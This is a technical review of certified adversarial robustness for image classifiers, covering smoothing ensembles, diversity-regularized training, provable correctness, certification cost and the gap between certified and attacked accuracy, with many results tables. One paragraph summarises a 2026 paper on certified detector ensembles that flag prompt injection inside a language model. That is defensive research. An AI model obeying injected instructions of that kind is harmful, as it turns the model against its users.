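| Training | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 65.8 → 69.0% | 42.2 → 49.8% | 22.0 → 29.8% | 10.8 → 15.0% |
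| CIFAR-10, consistency | 63.2 → 65.0% | 48.8 → 49.4% | 36.0 → 38.6% | 22.4 → 26.2% |
| CIFAR-10, noise and attacks | 52.6 → 52.4% | 46.0 → 45.8% | 37.2 → 38.8% | 28.0 → 30.4% |
| ImageNet, noise | 43.6 → 43.8% | 37.8 → 38.4% | 32.6 → 34.4% | 26.0 → 29.8% |
| ImageNet, consistency | 43.2 → 44.6% | 39.8 → 40.2% | 35.0 → 37.2% | 29.4 → 34.0% |
| ImageNet, noise and attacks | 40.6 → 38.6% | 38.6 → 36.0% | 33.8 → 34.0% | 29.8 → 30.0% |

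Most gains are between 1 and 5 percentage points and tend to be larger at larger radii. Ensembles of networks trained with attacks did slightly worse than a single network at small radii. Each figure comes from 500 images, so a two-point difference is ten images.

Training method often matters more than the number of members. At radius 1 on CIFAR-10, a single network with consistency training certified 36.0% of images, while ten networks trained with noise alone certified 29.8%. The paper's main result is a gain of 5% to 21% in average certified radius. That average can rise even when results on hard images get worse, but this is less of a concern here because certified accuracy also rose at most radii.

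Three to five members were enough for most of the improvement. An ensemble of three 20-layer networks trained with noise had a larger average certified radius than one 110-layer network, although the three together had only 47% as many parameters.

Horváth and colleagues also use agreement to reduce computation. In their K-Consensus rule, the members classify each noisy copy in a fixed order, starting with the most accurate. If the first K members agree, the system averages only their scores and skips the rest. On CIFAR-10 with ten members, K = 5 kept the whole gain in average certified radius and K = 2 kept 81% of it. A cascade's shortcut can make its certificates false, but K-Consensus certificates remain valid because the rule gives every noisy image a definite label. It therefore counts as a single base classifier, which the smoothing theorem covers.

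### Training members to be different

Yang and colleagues train the members together so that they differ in useful ways. Their method, Diversity-Regularized Training (DRT), adds two terms to the loss for each pair of members that both classify a noisy image correctly. Both terms use each member's margin, which is the true class's lead over the closest rival class. The first term is the length of the sum of the two margins' gradients, which is small when the gradients are short or point in opposite directions. The second term rewards large margins.

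Yang and colleagues get their certificates by smoothing the trained ensemble and applying the ordinary smoothing theorem, not from the condition that motivated DRT. For class probabilities averaged over Gaussian noise, β is at most 2/σ². With this value, the condition cannot certify a radius above about 0.71σ, even with the largest possible lead.

The table compares one network, a plain average of three, and an average of three trained with DRT. The members have 110 layers on CIFAR-10 and 50 on ImageNet.

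| Dataset and training | Model | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, noise | One network | 78.9% | 47.4% | 23.1% | 13.6% | 7.3% |
| | Average of three | 80.8% | 53.6% | 29.2% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| | With DRT | 81.5% | 57.9% | 34.2% | 24.9% | 16.4% |
| CIFAR-10, noise and attacks | One network | 68.9% | 54.4% | 34.8% | 21.9% | 15.7% |
| | Average of three | 71.8% | 57.8% | 36.2% | 24.2% | 16.0% |
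| | With DRT | 72.6% | 60.2% | 39.5% | 30.3% | 20.3% |
| ImageNet, noise and attacks | One network | 54.6% | 49.0% | 43.8% | 37.2% | 27.0% |
| | Average of three | 55.2% | 50.2% | 44.4% | 38.6% | 28.2% |
| | With DRT | 49.8% | 46.6% | 44.4% | 38.8% | 30.4% |

Yang and colleagues call the gains from plain averaging negligible, usually less than 2%. That fits their ImageNet results, but on CIFAR-10 with noise training, plain averaging added about 6 points of certified accuracy at radii 0.5 and 1.0. DRT added more at every radius on CIFAR-10. On MNIST at radius 2.5, it raised certified accuracy from 12.9% to 29.0%. On ImageNet, DRT lowered accuracy at small radii and raised it only at large ones.

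Part of DRT's gain may come from better members rather than from the differences between them. Both terms in the loss also push each network towards larger leads or gentler slopes, which would help that network even outside the ensemble. In tests that left out one term at a time, both contributed, and the gradient term mattered more at large radii.

Yang and colleagues also tried labeling each noisy copy with the prediction of the member that had the largest lead. The results were almost the same as with averaging.

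A better single model can certify more images than an ensemble at small radii. On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues' diffusion denoiser certified far more images than any of these ensembles at radius 0.5, but slightly fewer than DRT at radius 2.

### Newer ensemble certificates

Recent methods mostly change how the members are trained or chosen. Sadig and colleagues train each member at a different noise level, within 50% of a common base level, so that fewer adversarial examples transfer between members. Each member also learns from a teacher network's class probabilities instead of plain labels. They combine the members either by giving more weight to those with higher certified accuracy on held-out data, or by taking the geometric median, the set of class probabilities with the smallest total distance to the members' outputs, so that a few badly wrong members have little influence. The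 paper reports higher certified accuracy on average than earlier methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. Hidden gradients, which the paper also presents as a benefit, only hinder attacks and don't strengthen the certificate.

In dual smoothing, one network picks the noise level. Sun and colleagues point out that this network could instead pick among existing smoothed classifiers, each suited to different inputs, and the result would have the same kind of certificate.

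In *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026), the members are detectors attached to different layers of a language model. They look for prompt injection, malicious instructions hidden in text that the model reads. The system raises an alarm when at least Γ detectors do, and its certified radius against false alarms is the Γ-th smallest of the detectors' radii. If three detectors have radii of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and two must raise an alarm for the system to do so, the ensemble's radius is 0.5. The paper calls this radius exact, but in general it is only a lower bound, because the change that flips one detector may not flip another. The radii also measure changes to the model's internal activations, so they don't show how much an attacker could change the text.

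### From a stable answer to a correct one

All these certificates prove that a label is stable, but it may still be wrong. One can prove that it is correct by assuming that the true labelling rule belongs to a known set of classifiers.

For example, suppose the true rule is a threshold on a single number, with inputs at or above the threshold positive and inputs below it negative. The training data consist of a negative example at 2 and a positive one at 5, so the threshold must lie above 2 and no higher than 5. Every threshold in that range labels 6.5 positive, so 6.5 must be positive. The agreement region is the set of inputs on which all classifiers consistent with the data agree. Here it includes everything up to 2 and everything from 5 upwards.

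If an attacker can move an input by up to 1, the proof still holds at 6.5, because the original input was between 5.5 and 7.5 and all of that range is in the agreement region. At 5.5, the received input is provably positive, but the original could have been 4.5, whose label is unknown. At 4.8, even the received input has no proven label, since thresholds of 3 and 4.9 both fit the data but give it different labels. The system should abstain in both of these cases.

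Training labels can also be wrong. According to *Proofs as Explanations* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2025), Balcan and colleagues addressed this in 2022 with robustly reliable classifiers. Such a classifier returns a label and a number b, and guarantees that any allowed rule giving a different label makes more than b mistakes on the training data. If the true rule is allowed and at most b training examples are corrupted, the label must be correct.

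With only the two training examples above, a single wrong label could invalidate the proof at 6.5, because the positive example at 5 might really be negative. If we add positive examples at 5.5 and 6, any threshold that labels 6.5 negative gets three examples wrong, so the label at 6.5 holds with up to two corrupted examples. If an attacker may also have moved the input by 1, the original input could have been as low as 5.5. A threshold just above 5.5 gets only two examples wrong, so the guarantee allows for only one corrupted example.

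### Short proofs from training examples

Blum and colleagues ask how few training examples can prove a label to someone else. In the two-example case, the positive example at 5 alone proves that 6.5 is positive. If up to b examples may be corrupted, the proof needs b + 1 positive examples at or below the input.

For linear classifiers with d input values, a new input is provably positive if it lies in the convex hull of the positive examples, meaning that it is a weighted average of them. By Carathéodory's theorem, the proof never needs more than d + 1 of those examples. With two input values, three positive examples that form a triangle around the new input are enough. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so the proof could need 3,073 training images.

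Some simple sets of rules need very long proofs. If exactly one of n items is positive, proving that the last item is the positive one takes all n − 1 negative examples, because any item left out could be the positive one. Blum and colleagues show that, without corruption, the longest proof needed is exactly one example shorter than the hollow star number. This number is the size of the largest set of labelled examples that no allowed rule fits, but that some rule fits once any one example is removed. Allowing for b corrupted examples makes the longest proof at least b + 1 times as long.

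The amount of training data needed to find a proof depends on how close the input is to the true boundary. If the true boundary is a threshold, proving that an input is positive requires a positive training example between the threshold and the input. If 1% of the data falls there, it takes 100 examples on average to get one.

### Why a few trained networks are not enough

An ensemble that outputs a label only when its members are unanimous resembles an agreement region, but it includes only the classifiers that were trained. Suppose three training runs on the two-example data produce thresholds of 3.4, 3.5 and 3.6. All three label 4.8 positive, and each can certify that label at radius 1. If the true threshold is 4.9, the label is wrong even though the members are unanimous and all their certificates are correct. The high correlation between the networks in Horváth and colleagues' experiment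 suggests that changing only the random seed produces a small part of the range of classifiers that the data allow.

Training more networks isn't enough, because the proof has to cover every classifier that fits the training data. The verifiers described earlier keep a network's weights fixed and search over inputs, whereas this search would have to cover all the weights that fit the data. Even if it succeeded, the system would probably have to abstain on almost every new image. A large network can usually fit its training images plus one more image with any label, so some network that fits the data would disagree with the others.

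A narrower set of rules gives a larger agreement region but is less likely to contain the true rule. If the positive inputs in the threshold example are those between 3 and 6, both training examples still have the right labels, but the supposedly proven label at 6.5 is wrong.

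## How much computation does a certificate take?

Certified robustness takes computation in training the network, certifying inputs, and answering queries. Training happens once per network. A developer who only wants to publish a certified accuracy can certify a test set before release, while a system that abstains when it has no certificate must try to certify every query. Most methods can answer a query with one forward pass, meaning one run of the network on one input, but randomized smoothing can take 100 forward passes even for an uncertified answer.

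Hu and colleagues, whose LipNeXt needs a single pass, call the computation for smoothing certificates "prohibitive" and point out that it has limited most tests to 1,000 images or fewer. Whether it is prohibitive depends largely on the radius, which determines how many noisy copies a certificate needs.

### The price of a larger radius

When all n noisy copies agree, the certified radius is σ·Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). With an allowed failure probability α of 0.001, this is 2.46σ for 1,000 copies, 3.20σ for 10,000 and 3.81σ for 100,000. Solving for n gives the smallest number of copies that can certify a radius r:

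n = ln(α) / ln(Φ(r/σ)), rounded up.

| Radius | Fewest copies, all agreeing |
| --- | --- |
| σ | 40 |
| 2σ | 301 |
| 3σ | 5,114 |
| 4σ | about 218,000 |
| 5σ | about 24 million |

The number rises so steeply because it is roughly 6.9 divided by the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds r/σ, and that probability shrinks faster than exponentially as r/σ grows.

When the vote is divided, extra copies help less. If 99% of the copies agree, 1,000 of them certify a radius of 1.98σ, 10,000 certify 2.21σ and 100,000 certify 2.29σ. At that level of agreement, no number of copies can certify more than 2.33σ.

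Lowering the failure probability α adds much less computation, because α enters the formula only through its logarithm. Going from one failure in a thousand to one in a billion triples the number of noisy copies, from 40 to 120 at radius σ. This slow growth weakens Hu and colleagues' objection that lowering smoothing's error rate takes many more noisy copies.

### Ensembles and early stopping

An ensemble of k equally large members needs k passes for every noisy copy, so ten members need a million passes for 100,000 copies. The K-Consensus rule described earlier skips the remaining members when the first K agree. If those K members agree on a fraction a of the copies, the average number of passes per copy is K + (1 − a)(k − K). With k = 10, K = 2 and a = 0.8, the average is 3.6 passes instead of 10.

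A system can also stop sampling once the vote is clear enough. The usual confidence limit is valid only for a single check at a sample size fixed in advance, so the system can't keep checking the count and stop when it looks favourable. One solution is to divide the failure probability among several planned checks, for example 0.025% for each check after 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 copies. If the first 100 copies all receive the same label, the system can certify a radius of about 1.4σ and stop. With ten members, that takes 1,000 passes instead of a million, even without K-Consensus.

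Confidence sequences do this more efficiently, with limits that stay valid whenever sampling stops. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, timed one that Voráček proposed in 2024. With σ = 0.5 and up to 100,000 copies, it cut the time per image from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds on ImageNet. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 hardly changed, from 41.4% to 40.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 45.4% to 45.6% on ImageNet. Each input keeps the same kind of guarantee, so newer shortcuts should be compared with this method instead of with sampling a fixed 100,000 copies.

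### Approving an answer from one noisy copy

The proxy certificates that Zargarbashi and colleagues proposed in November 2026 save more but give up the guarantee for individual inputs. The proxy approves an answer if the network's score for it on a single noisy copy is above a threshold. To set the threshold, they run full smoothing on 200 to 500 unlabelled images and count those that the proxy would approve but full smoothing can't certify. They then choose the lowest threshold for which

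(1 + count) / (n + 1) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ),

where n is the number of calibration images. The right-hand side is the permitted false-approval rate of 5%, reduced because an attacker can move the input to make approval more likely. With σ = 0.5, it is 2.7% at radius 0.14, 0.4% at 0.5 and 0.08% at 0.75. With 500 images, the left-hand side is at least 1/501, or 0.2%, so at radius 0.75 the proxy can't approve anything.

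The table shows certified accuracy for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. For the proxy, this is the share of images it classified correctly and approved.

| L2 radius | Full smoothing | Proxy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.14 | 56.08% | 48.53% |
| 0.25 | 53.61% | 41.70% |
| 0.5 | 47.62% | 28.04% |
| 0.75 | 41.12% | – |

Full smoothing used 2,000 passes here, 50 to choose the label and 1,950 to certify it. The proxy certifies with one pass instead of 1,950 but still needs the 50 to choose the label, so it uses 51. A variant that also takes the label from the proxy's noisy copy needs only one pass, but its answer depends on a single random draw.

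The 5% limit is on false approvals as a share of all inputs. At radius 0.14 the proxy approved only 56% of inputs, so up to about one approval in eleven could be false without breaking the guarantee. The measured rate was 2.29% of all inputs. The limit is an average over possible calibration sets, and in one test with a vision transformer the measured rate was 5.79%.

The proxy can also act as a first filter, with full smoothing run only on the inputs it rejects. At radius 0.14, this took 829 passes on average and approved 72.35% of images, compared with 70.06% for full smoothing alone. The 2.29-point difference equals the measured false-approval rate, which is the share of images that the proxy approved but full smoothing could not certify. Some of these images may still be robust.

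More computation during calibration makes larger radii possible. With 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image, the proxy approved 38.9% of images at radius 0.75 for the vision transformer, while full smoothing certified 59.8%.

### Predicting the vote with a second network

In *RRISE* (June 2026), Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues train a second network to predict the vote shares from the clean image. One pass through this network gives a predicted share q for the top class. They subtract a safety offset δ and report the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(q − δ). They choose δ using held-out images with known votes, so that q − δ is no higher than the true share for a chosen proportion of inputs.

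To prepare RRISE on CIFAR-10, the researchers classified 10,000 noisy copies of each of the 50,000 training images, which took 500 million forward passes. That is about 17 times the computation for training the original classifier, if a training step counts as three forward passes. RRISE takes less total computation than smoothing with 10,000 copies after about 50,000 queries. This equals the number of training images because preparing one image takes as many passes as certifying one query by smoothing. Other methods adapt the number of copies to each image and average 2,400 to 2,800. RRISE takes less total computation than these after 180,000 to 210,000 queries.

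In the main results, the reported radius may be too large for up to 25% of inputs, whereas ordinary smoothing usually allows a 0.1% chance of error on each input. A stricter limit requires a larger offset δ, which reduces the largest possible radius, σ·Φ⁻¹(1 − δ), even for a fully confident prediction. On CIFAR-10, δ is 0.02 at a 25% failure rate, 0.22 at 5% and 0.40 at 1%, so the largest possible radius falls from 2.05σ to 0.77σ and then 0.25σ. Ordinary smoothing with a 25% failure probability could certify 2.2σ from 100 noisy copies of an input if all of them received the same label.

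On CIFAR-100, the offset δ at a 5% failure rate is 0.57. Since q is at most 1, q − δ is at most 0.43, which is below the one half needed for a certificate, so no input can be certified. Yet the paper lists the same certified accuracy, 33.91%, at every failure rate, including 5%. That figure can't include the offset, and this undermines the paper's main claim that RRISE comes within 0.84 points of the certified accuracy of ordinary smoothing.

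### Replacing the vote with a formula

Laplace-bridged smoothing, which Lin and colleagues introduced in April 2026, runs the network once on the clean image instead of on noisy copies, and computes how the last layer's features change with each pixel. It assumes that the features respond linearly to noise, so that the class scores follow a normal distribution, and approximates the resulting class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over shares that add up to 1. Finally, it draws 100,000 samples from this distribution, counts how often the predicted class has the largest share, and converts a lower confidence limit on that proportion into a radius with the usual smoothing formula.

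The confidence limit covers only the sampling error in the last step. More samples reduce that error, but not any error from the approximations. Linear approximations work for small changes, but noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 28 on a CIFAR-10 image. Lin and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the Dirichlet step, but the bound assumes that the scores vary little and contains a constant that the method never computes. The certificate also doesn't allow for this error.

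The reported results suggest that the error is very large. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, ordinary smoothing with σ = 0.5 certified 0.0% of images at radius 1, while Laplace-bridged smoothing reported 75.2%. At this σ, a radius of 1 requires the top class to win at least 97.7% of the vote. Ordinary smoothing measured that vote directly, with 100,000 noisy copies per image, and no correctly classified image reached this level. The radii from Laplace-bridged smoothing are therefore not certificates for the smoothed classifier. The smoothing theorem doesn't apply to the approximation itself either, because the method fits a new linear model at every input instead of averaging one fixed classifier over noise.

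### Are certificates too expensive to deploy?

The table compares the computation needed to certify one image. Radii are L2 unless marked otherwise. The size of the weights is calculated from the number of parameters.

| Method | Network and radius | Passes | Time and hardware | Weights | Guarantee for each input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lipschitz constant | LipNeXt, ImageNet, 0.14 | 1 | – | 4 GB | certain |
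| Branch and bound | wide CIFAR-10 network, L-infinity 2/255 | varies | up to 1,000 s | – | certain |
| Smoothing | ResNet-50, ImageNet, up to 3.81σ | 100,000 | 110 s, RTX 2080 Ti | 0.1 GB | 99.9% |
| Smoothing | ViT-B/16, ImageNet, up to 1.9 | 100,000 | 123.5 s, A100 | 0.3 GB | 99.9% |
| Smoothing, early stopping | ViT-B/16, ImageNet, up to about 1.9 | varies | 24.9 s, A100 | 0.3 GB | 99.9% |
| Smoothing | SqueezeNet, CIFAR-10, up to 3.81σ | 100,000 | 690.9 s, Raspberry Pi 4 | under 5 MB | 99.9% |
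| Proxy | ResNet-50, ImageNet, 0.14 | 51 | – | 0.1 GB | none, average only |
| RRISE | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, up to 0.51 | 1 | – | 45 MB | none, average only |
| Laplace-bridged | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 1, plus derivatives | 10.8 s, A100 | 0.3 GB | none |

Smoothing needs little memory beyond what the base network uses, since the network can process the noisy copies of the input a few at a time. Backward bound propagation can need much more, because it stores a coefficient for each pair of neurons in two layers. For two layers of 10,000 neurons each, that is 100 million numbers, or 0.4 GB.

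Lipschitz networks can be certified in live use because the certificate adds almost no computation to the pass that produces the answer. Their main drawbacks are the training they require and their lower accuracy. Interval bounds take about two passes, so they are also practical in live use if the network was trained for them. Branch and bound is too slow and unpredictable for most live systems, since it can reach the time limit on a hard image without finding an answer. It is practical for checking a fixed set of inputs before release. Small networks like those for ACAS Xu need it only once, because the proof covers whole regions of possible inputs.

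For smoothing, the computation depends on the radius. Park and colleagues report that Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to process 100,000 copies of an ImageNet image on an RTX 2080 Ti, a 2018 graphics card, or about 1.1 milliseconds per copy. If time is proportional to the number of copies and the classifier gives them all the same label, a certificate takes 0.04 seconds at radius σ, 0.33 seconds at 2σ and 5.6 seconds at 3σ. A service that screens uploaded files could often wait that long. A camera system that handles 30 frames per second has only 0.033 seconds for each frame, so even radius σ would take too long on this card.

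Ordinary smoothing is more practical on small devices than the largest reported speed-ups suggest. On a Raspberry Pi 4, Lin and colleagues measured 690.9 seconds for ordinary smoothing and 1.4 seconds for their method, a 494-fold difference. But the slower time was for classifying 100,000 noisy copies of an image, or about 7 milliseconds per copy. At that rate, a network trained on noisy images could get a valid certificate of radius σ in 0.28 seconds from 40 copies, if it gave them all the same label.

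## How far is certified accuracy from accuracy under attack, and why?

Adversarially trained networks have the highest accuracies under attack, but verifiers can hardly certify them. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues publicly rank such networks in *RobustBench*. They run AutoAttack on every entry and welcome stronger attacks on particular networks, because the ranking uses the lowest accuracy anyone has found. The top network on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity radius of 8/255 has 73.7% accuracy under attack and comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 98 entries in this category, the newest from 2024.

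Each row of the table gives the best certified accuracy and the best accuracy under attack for the same dataset, norm and radius. The two accuracies come from different networks.

| Test | Certified | Under attack | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 2/255 | 66.0% (competition network) | at least 73.7% | at least 7.7 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 40.4% (SortNet) | 73.7% (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 33.3 |
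| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 65.5% (Carlini and colleagues) | 85.0% (RobustBench leader) | 19.5 |
| TinyImageNet, L-infinity 1/255 | 30.7% (MTL-IBP, retuned) | 33.2% (small network) | 2.5 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | none | 59.7% (RobustBench leader) | – |

RobustBench has no category for 2/255. But any adversarial example within 2/255 is also within 8/255, so the 8/255 leader's accuracy under attack should be at least 73.7% at the smaller radius. That accuracy can't exceed the model's ordinary accuracy of 93.7%, so the gap at 2/255 should be between 7.7 and 27.7 points.

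SortNet may no longer hold the certified record at 8/255, because Altstidl and colleagues reported gains from generated training images in 2024. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* lists 3.95 points as their largest gain in any experiment. Even a gain that large over SortNet would put the record at about 44%.

The certified accuracy at L2 radius 0.5 is probabilistic. The best deterministic figure is lower, since LipNeXt certifies only 55.8% even at the smaller radius of 0.42. The gap on TinyImageNet is probably misleadingly small, because the attacked network has only seven layers and a larger one would likely be more accurate under attack.

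ImageNet has no certified accuracy that can be compared directly with accuracy under attack. Covering an L-infinity radius of 4/255 on a 224-by-224 photograph requires an L2 certificate of radius 6.1, and the best smoothing methods reached only 23.4% certified accuracy at radius 3. Certified training has reached 14.1% certified accuracy at an L-infinity radius of 1/255, but on images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels.

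### Pairs that don't match

Papers on Lipschitz networks usually most prominently report results at an L2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. LipNeXt certifies 81.7% of CIFAR-10 images at that radius. The best network under attack at 8/255 has a lower accuracy, 73.7%, but changing every value by 8/255 moves the image about twelve times as far in L2 distance. The RobustBench leader at L2 0.5 is a fairer comparison. Its accuracy under attack at 0.14 must lie between 85.0%, its accuracy under attack at 0.5, and 95.5%, its accuracy without an attack.

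*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) plots certified accuracy for L2 changes together with accuracy under L-infinity attacks, so the two aren't directly comparable. The paper attributes the gap at large radii to the difference in norms, but takes the gap at small radii as confirmation that certificates are pessimistic. The norms differ at small radii too, so neither gap measures how pessimistic the certificates are.

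### Attacking and certifying the same network

Certified accuracy can differ from accuracy under attack for three reasons. The proof may be too loose, or run out of time, on an image that is robust. The attack may miss an adversarial example. The certified network may also be a worse classifier because of the changes made to make its robustness provable. On a single network, only the first two reasons apply, and together they account for the full amount by which accuracy under attack exceeds certified accuracy.

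*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* measured certified accuracy and accuracy under attack for its AD-CERT networks. It also measured accuracy under attack for their adversarially trained teachers, which have the same seven-layer architecture.

| Test | Teacher, under attack | AD-CERT, under attack | AD-CERT, certified | In doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.97% | 98.55% | 98.53% | 0.02 |
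| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.83% | 94.64% | 93.98% | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 72.41% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 3.31 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.99% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 0.85 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 33.16% | 31.14% | 28.19% | 2.95 |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, only 85 of the 10,000 test images are in doubt, meaning that they survived AutoAttack but were not proved robust. The number in doubt depends heavily on training. When the same researchers retrained CC-Dist at 2/255, its accuracy under attack was 70.0%, slightly higher than AD-CERT's, but they could certify only 59.8%, which leaves about ten points in doubt.

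Given enough time, a complete verifier can determine whether an image is in doubt because the proof was loose or because the attack missed an adversarial example. Verifiers settled every question on the small ACAS Xu networks, but on CIFAR-10 they run out of time on some images. In the run on six competition networks described earlier, α,β-CROWN left 1.3% of images undecided at 8/255 and at least 6% at 2/255. Both shares are larger than the total share of images in doubt for AD-CERT. This suggests that most of AD-CERT's doubtful images are unfinished proofs, although the networks are different.

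More time would probably not settle many of the undecided images. Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image and still found the same best trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. For SABR at 2/255, this reduced total verification time from 1,585 hours to 227.

The verifier certified none of the first ten images for any of the teachers. With so few images, a true certified share as high as 26% would still give that result one time in twenty. Even at 26%, the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack for the teacher at 2/255 would be at least 46 points. Nearly all of that gap probably comes from the proofs, which are loose partly because of the convex relaxation barrier. On the AD-CERT networks, where a verifier could check AutoAttack's results, the attack missed adversarial examples for at most 3.3% of images. This is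 imperfect evidence about the teachers, because networks trained for provability may also be easier to attack thoroughly.

### How much do attacks miss?

An attack can give a badly wrong estimate of an unusual defence's robustness. AutoAttack, for example, overstated the robustness of the "ensemble everything everywhere" system by about 50 points. Croce and colleagues try to keep such cases out of the ranking by generally accepting only networks whose gradients are not zero everywhere, whose predictions involve no randomness, and which run no optimisation while classifying.

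Within those limits the corrections are smaller, but they can still change the ranking. Bunzel ranks a network called MeanSparse first at 8/255, with 75.28% under AutoAttack. It is second, with 73.10%, in the list that Croce and colleagues distribute with their software. RobustBench accepts outside evaluations that use attacks adapted to a particular defence, and one of these probably explains the difference. MeanSparse adds a step that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features, and a standard attack may handle that step poorly.

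*Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* reports an attack that succeeded more often than AutoAttack on 105 robust models and took less computation. It lets the search leave the permitted ball temporarily before bringing the image back inside. The leader's true robust accuracy is therefore probably somewhat below 73.7%. But AutoAttack would have to miss adversarial examples for a third of all test images for missed attacks alone to explain the gap to SortNet.

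### The price of being provable

Adversarial training reduces accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 96 of the networks in the 8/255 category with standard networks of the same or a closely related design and found an average loss of 7.6 percentage points. Certified training reduces this accuracy much further. At 8/255, the AD-CERT teacher classifies 73.6% of unaltered images correctly, while AD-CERT classifies 53.7% correctly.

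Accuracy under attack falls much less than ordinary accuracy, by 5.3 points from the teacher to AD-CERT. The teacher classifies 31.6% of images correctly without an attack but wrongly under one, compared with 17.0% for AD-CERT. Most of the ordinary accuracy lost through certified training could therefore have been removed by an attacker anyway. On MNIST at radius 0.3, AD-CERT is slightly more accurate under attack than its teacher.

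These figures allow a rough split of the 37.9 points between AD-CERT's certified accuracy at 8/255 and the RobustBench leader's accuracy under attack.

| Source of the gap | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Loose or unfinished proofs and missed attacks, on AD-CERT | 0.9 |
| Lower accuracy under attack than the teacher of the same architecture | 5.3 |
| Advantage of the RobustBench leader over that teacher | 31.7 |

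The last row mostly reflects a much larger network and far more training data. How much of the difference is due to requiring a proof depends on whether certified training could use the same resources. For L-infinity, the evidence so far is discouraging. The wider of the two competition networks trained at 2/255 had lower certified accuracy than the smaller one. Training with tighter bounds is not an easy fix either, because it tends to produce worse networks.

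### What scale does for accuracy under attack

Bartoldson and colleagues studied how much scale can improve adversarial training. They trained their best network on 300 million unique generated images, or 6,000 for every image in CIFAR-10's training set, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Part of the gain came from using computation more efficiently. With the same amount of computation as the previous record holder, they trained a network less than a third as large that scored about one point higher.

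They predicted the loss of larger training runs with the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A, B, E, α and β are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and dataset grow, while E remains. B and E also depend on the quality of the generated images, so the formula can estimate what perfect images would achieve.

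Even with perfect images and unlimited computation, the predicted accuracy under attack levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 graphics processors. That is close to a billion times the study's largest run, so the exact figure is not very reliable. A safer conclusion is that progress through scale alone has become very slow.

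They then asked whether people could do better than 90%. Three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. Assuming that people would get all the others right, average human accuracy was 90.5%. They judged 727 of the images invalid, because the original object was no longer recognisable or the image now seemed to show something else. Without those images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%.

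Three labellers from one team are a small sample, and the attacks targeted the network rather than the people. But if some images within 8/255 of a test image show a different object, a classifier that labels them as people do can't have a certificate at that radius for that test image. Such images limit both certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

### What more data does for certified accuracy

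Generated images have helped both kinds of training. In the RobustBench list, a network design called WideResNet-70-16 had 57.1% under attack at 8/255 in 2020 without extra data, and 70.7% in 2023 with generated images. Some of those 13.6 points came from other changes in training. On the certified side, Hu and colleagues trained the same 256-million-parameter LipNeXt with and without generated images:

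| L2 radius | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 36/255 | 73.2 → 79.2% | 44.1 → 51.2% |
| 72/255 | 58.8 → 68.0% | 31.9 → 38.5% |
| 108/255 | 43.3 → 54.9% | 22.2 → 27.5% |

Generated data has raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, with gains that nearly double between the smallest and largest radius. These gains are comparable to the gain under attack, so generated data has not obviously closed the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

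Further gains will probably be slow. Prach and Lampert estimate that certified accuracy rises by about 5% with each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set. Adding four million generated images doubles the set more than six times, which at that rate should add well over 20 points. LiResNet gained 8.3 points, or about 1.3 per doubling. Generated images may help less than real ones, or the benefit of each doubling may shrink. If each doubling kept adding 1.3 points, going from four million images to the 300 million that Bartoldson and colleagues used would add about eight points.

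### How much of a difference is luck?

The 2026 seed study from the first section trained ten small residual networks on MNIST, stopping each at 99.4% ordinary accuracy, and ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test images with a limit of five minutes per image. At an L-infinity radius of 0.007, α,β-CROWN certified 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between seeds. For recognising frost in Mars photographs, the largest standard deviation was 11.8 points. The study also examined 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which reported a confidence interval, and found that their largest gains ranged from 2.0 to 9.9 points.

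*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* goes too far in concluding that such gains are likely unconvincing, because its networks had ordinary rather than certified training. It also measured them at radii where certified accuracy drops steeply, from 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so many images lose their certificates if one seed produces slightly looser bounds than another.

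Certified training seems much steadier, with a standard deviation of at most about half a point in Kaulen and colleagues' tests. With a standard deviation of half a point, single runs of two equally good methods could easily differ by 1.4 points. LipNeXt's eight-point gain over LiResNet on ImageNet at L2 radius 1 is probably too large to be due to chance, though results from several seeds would be more convincing.

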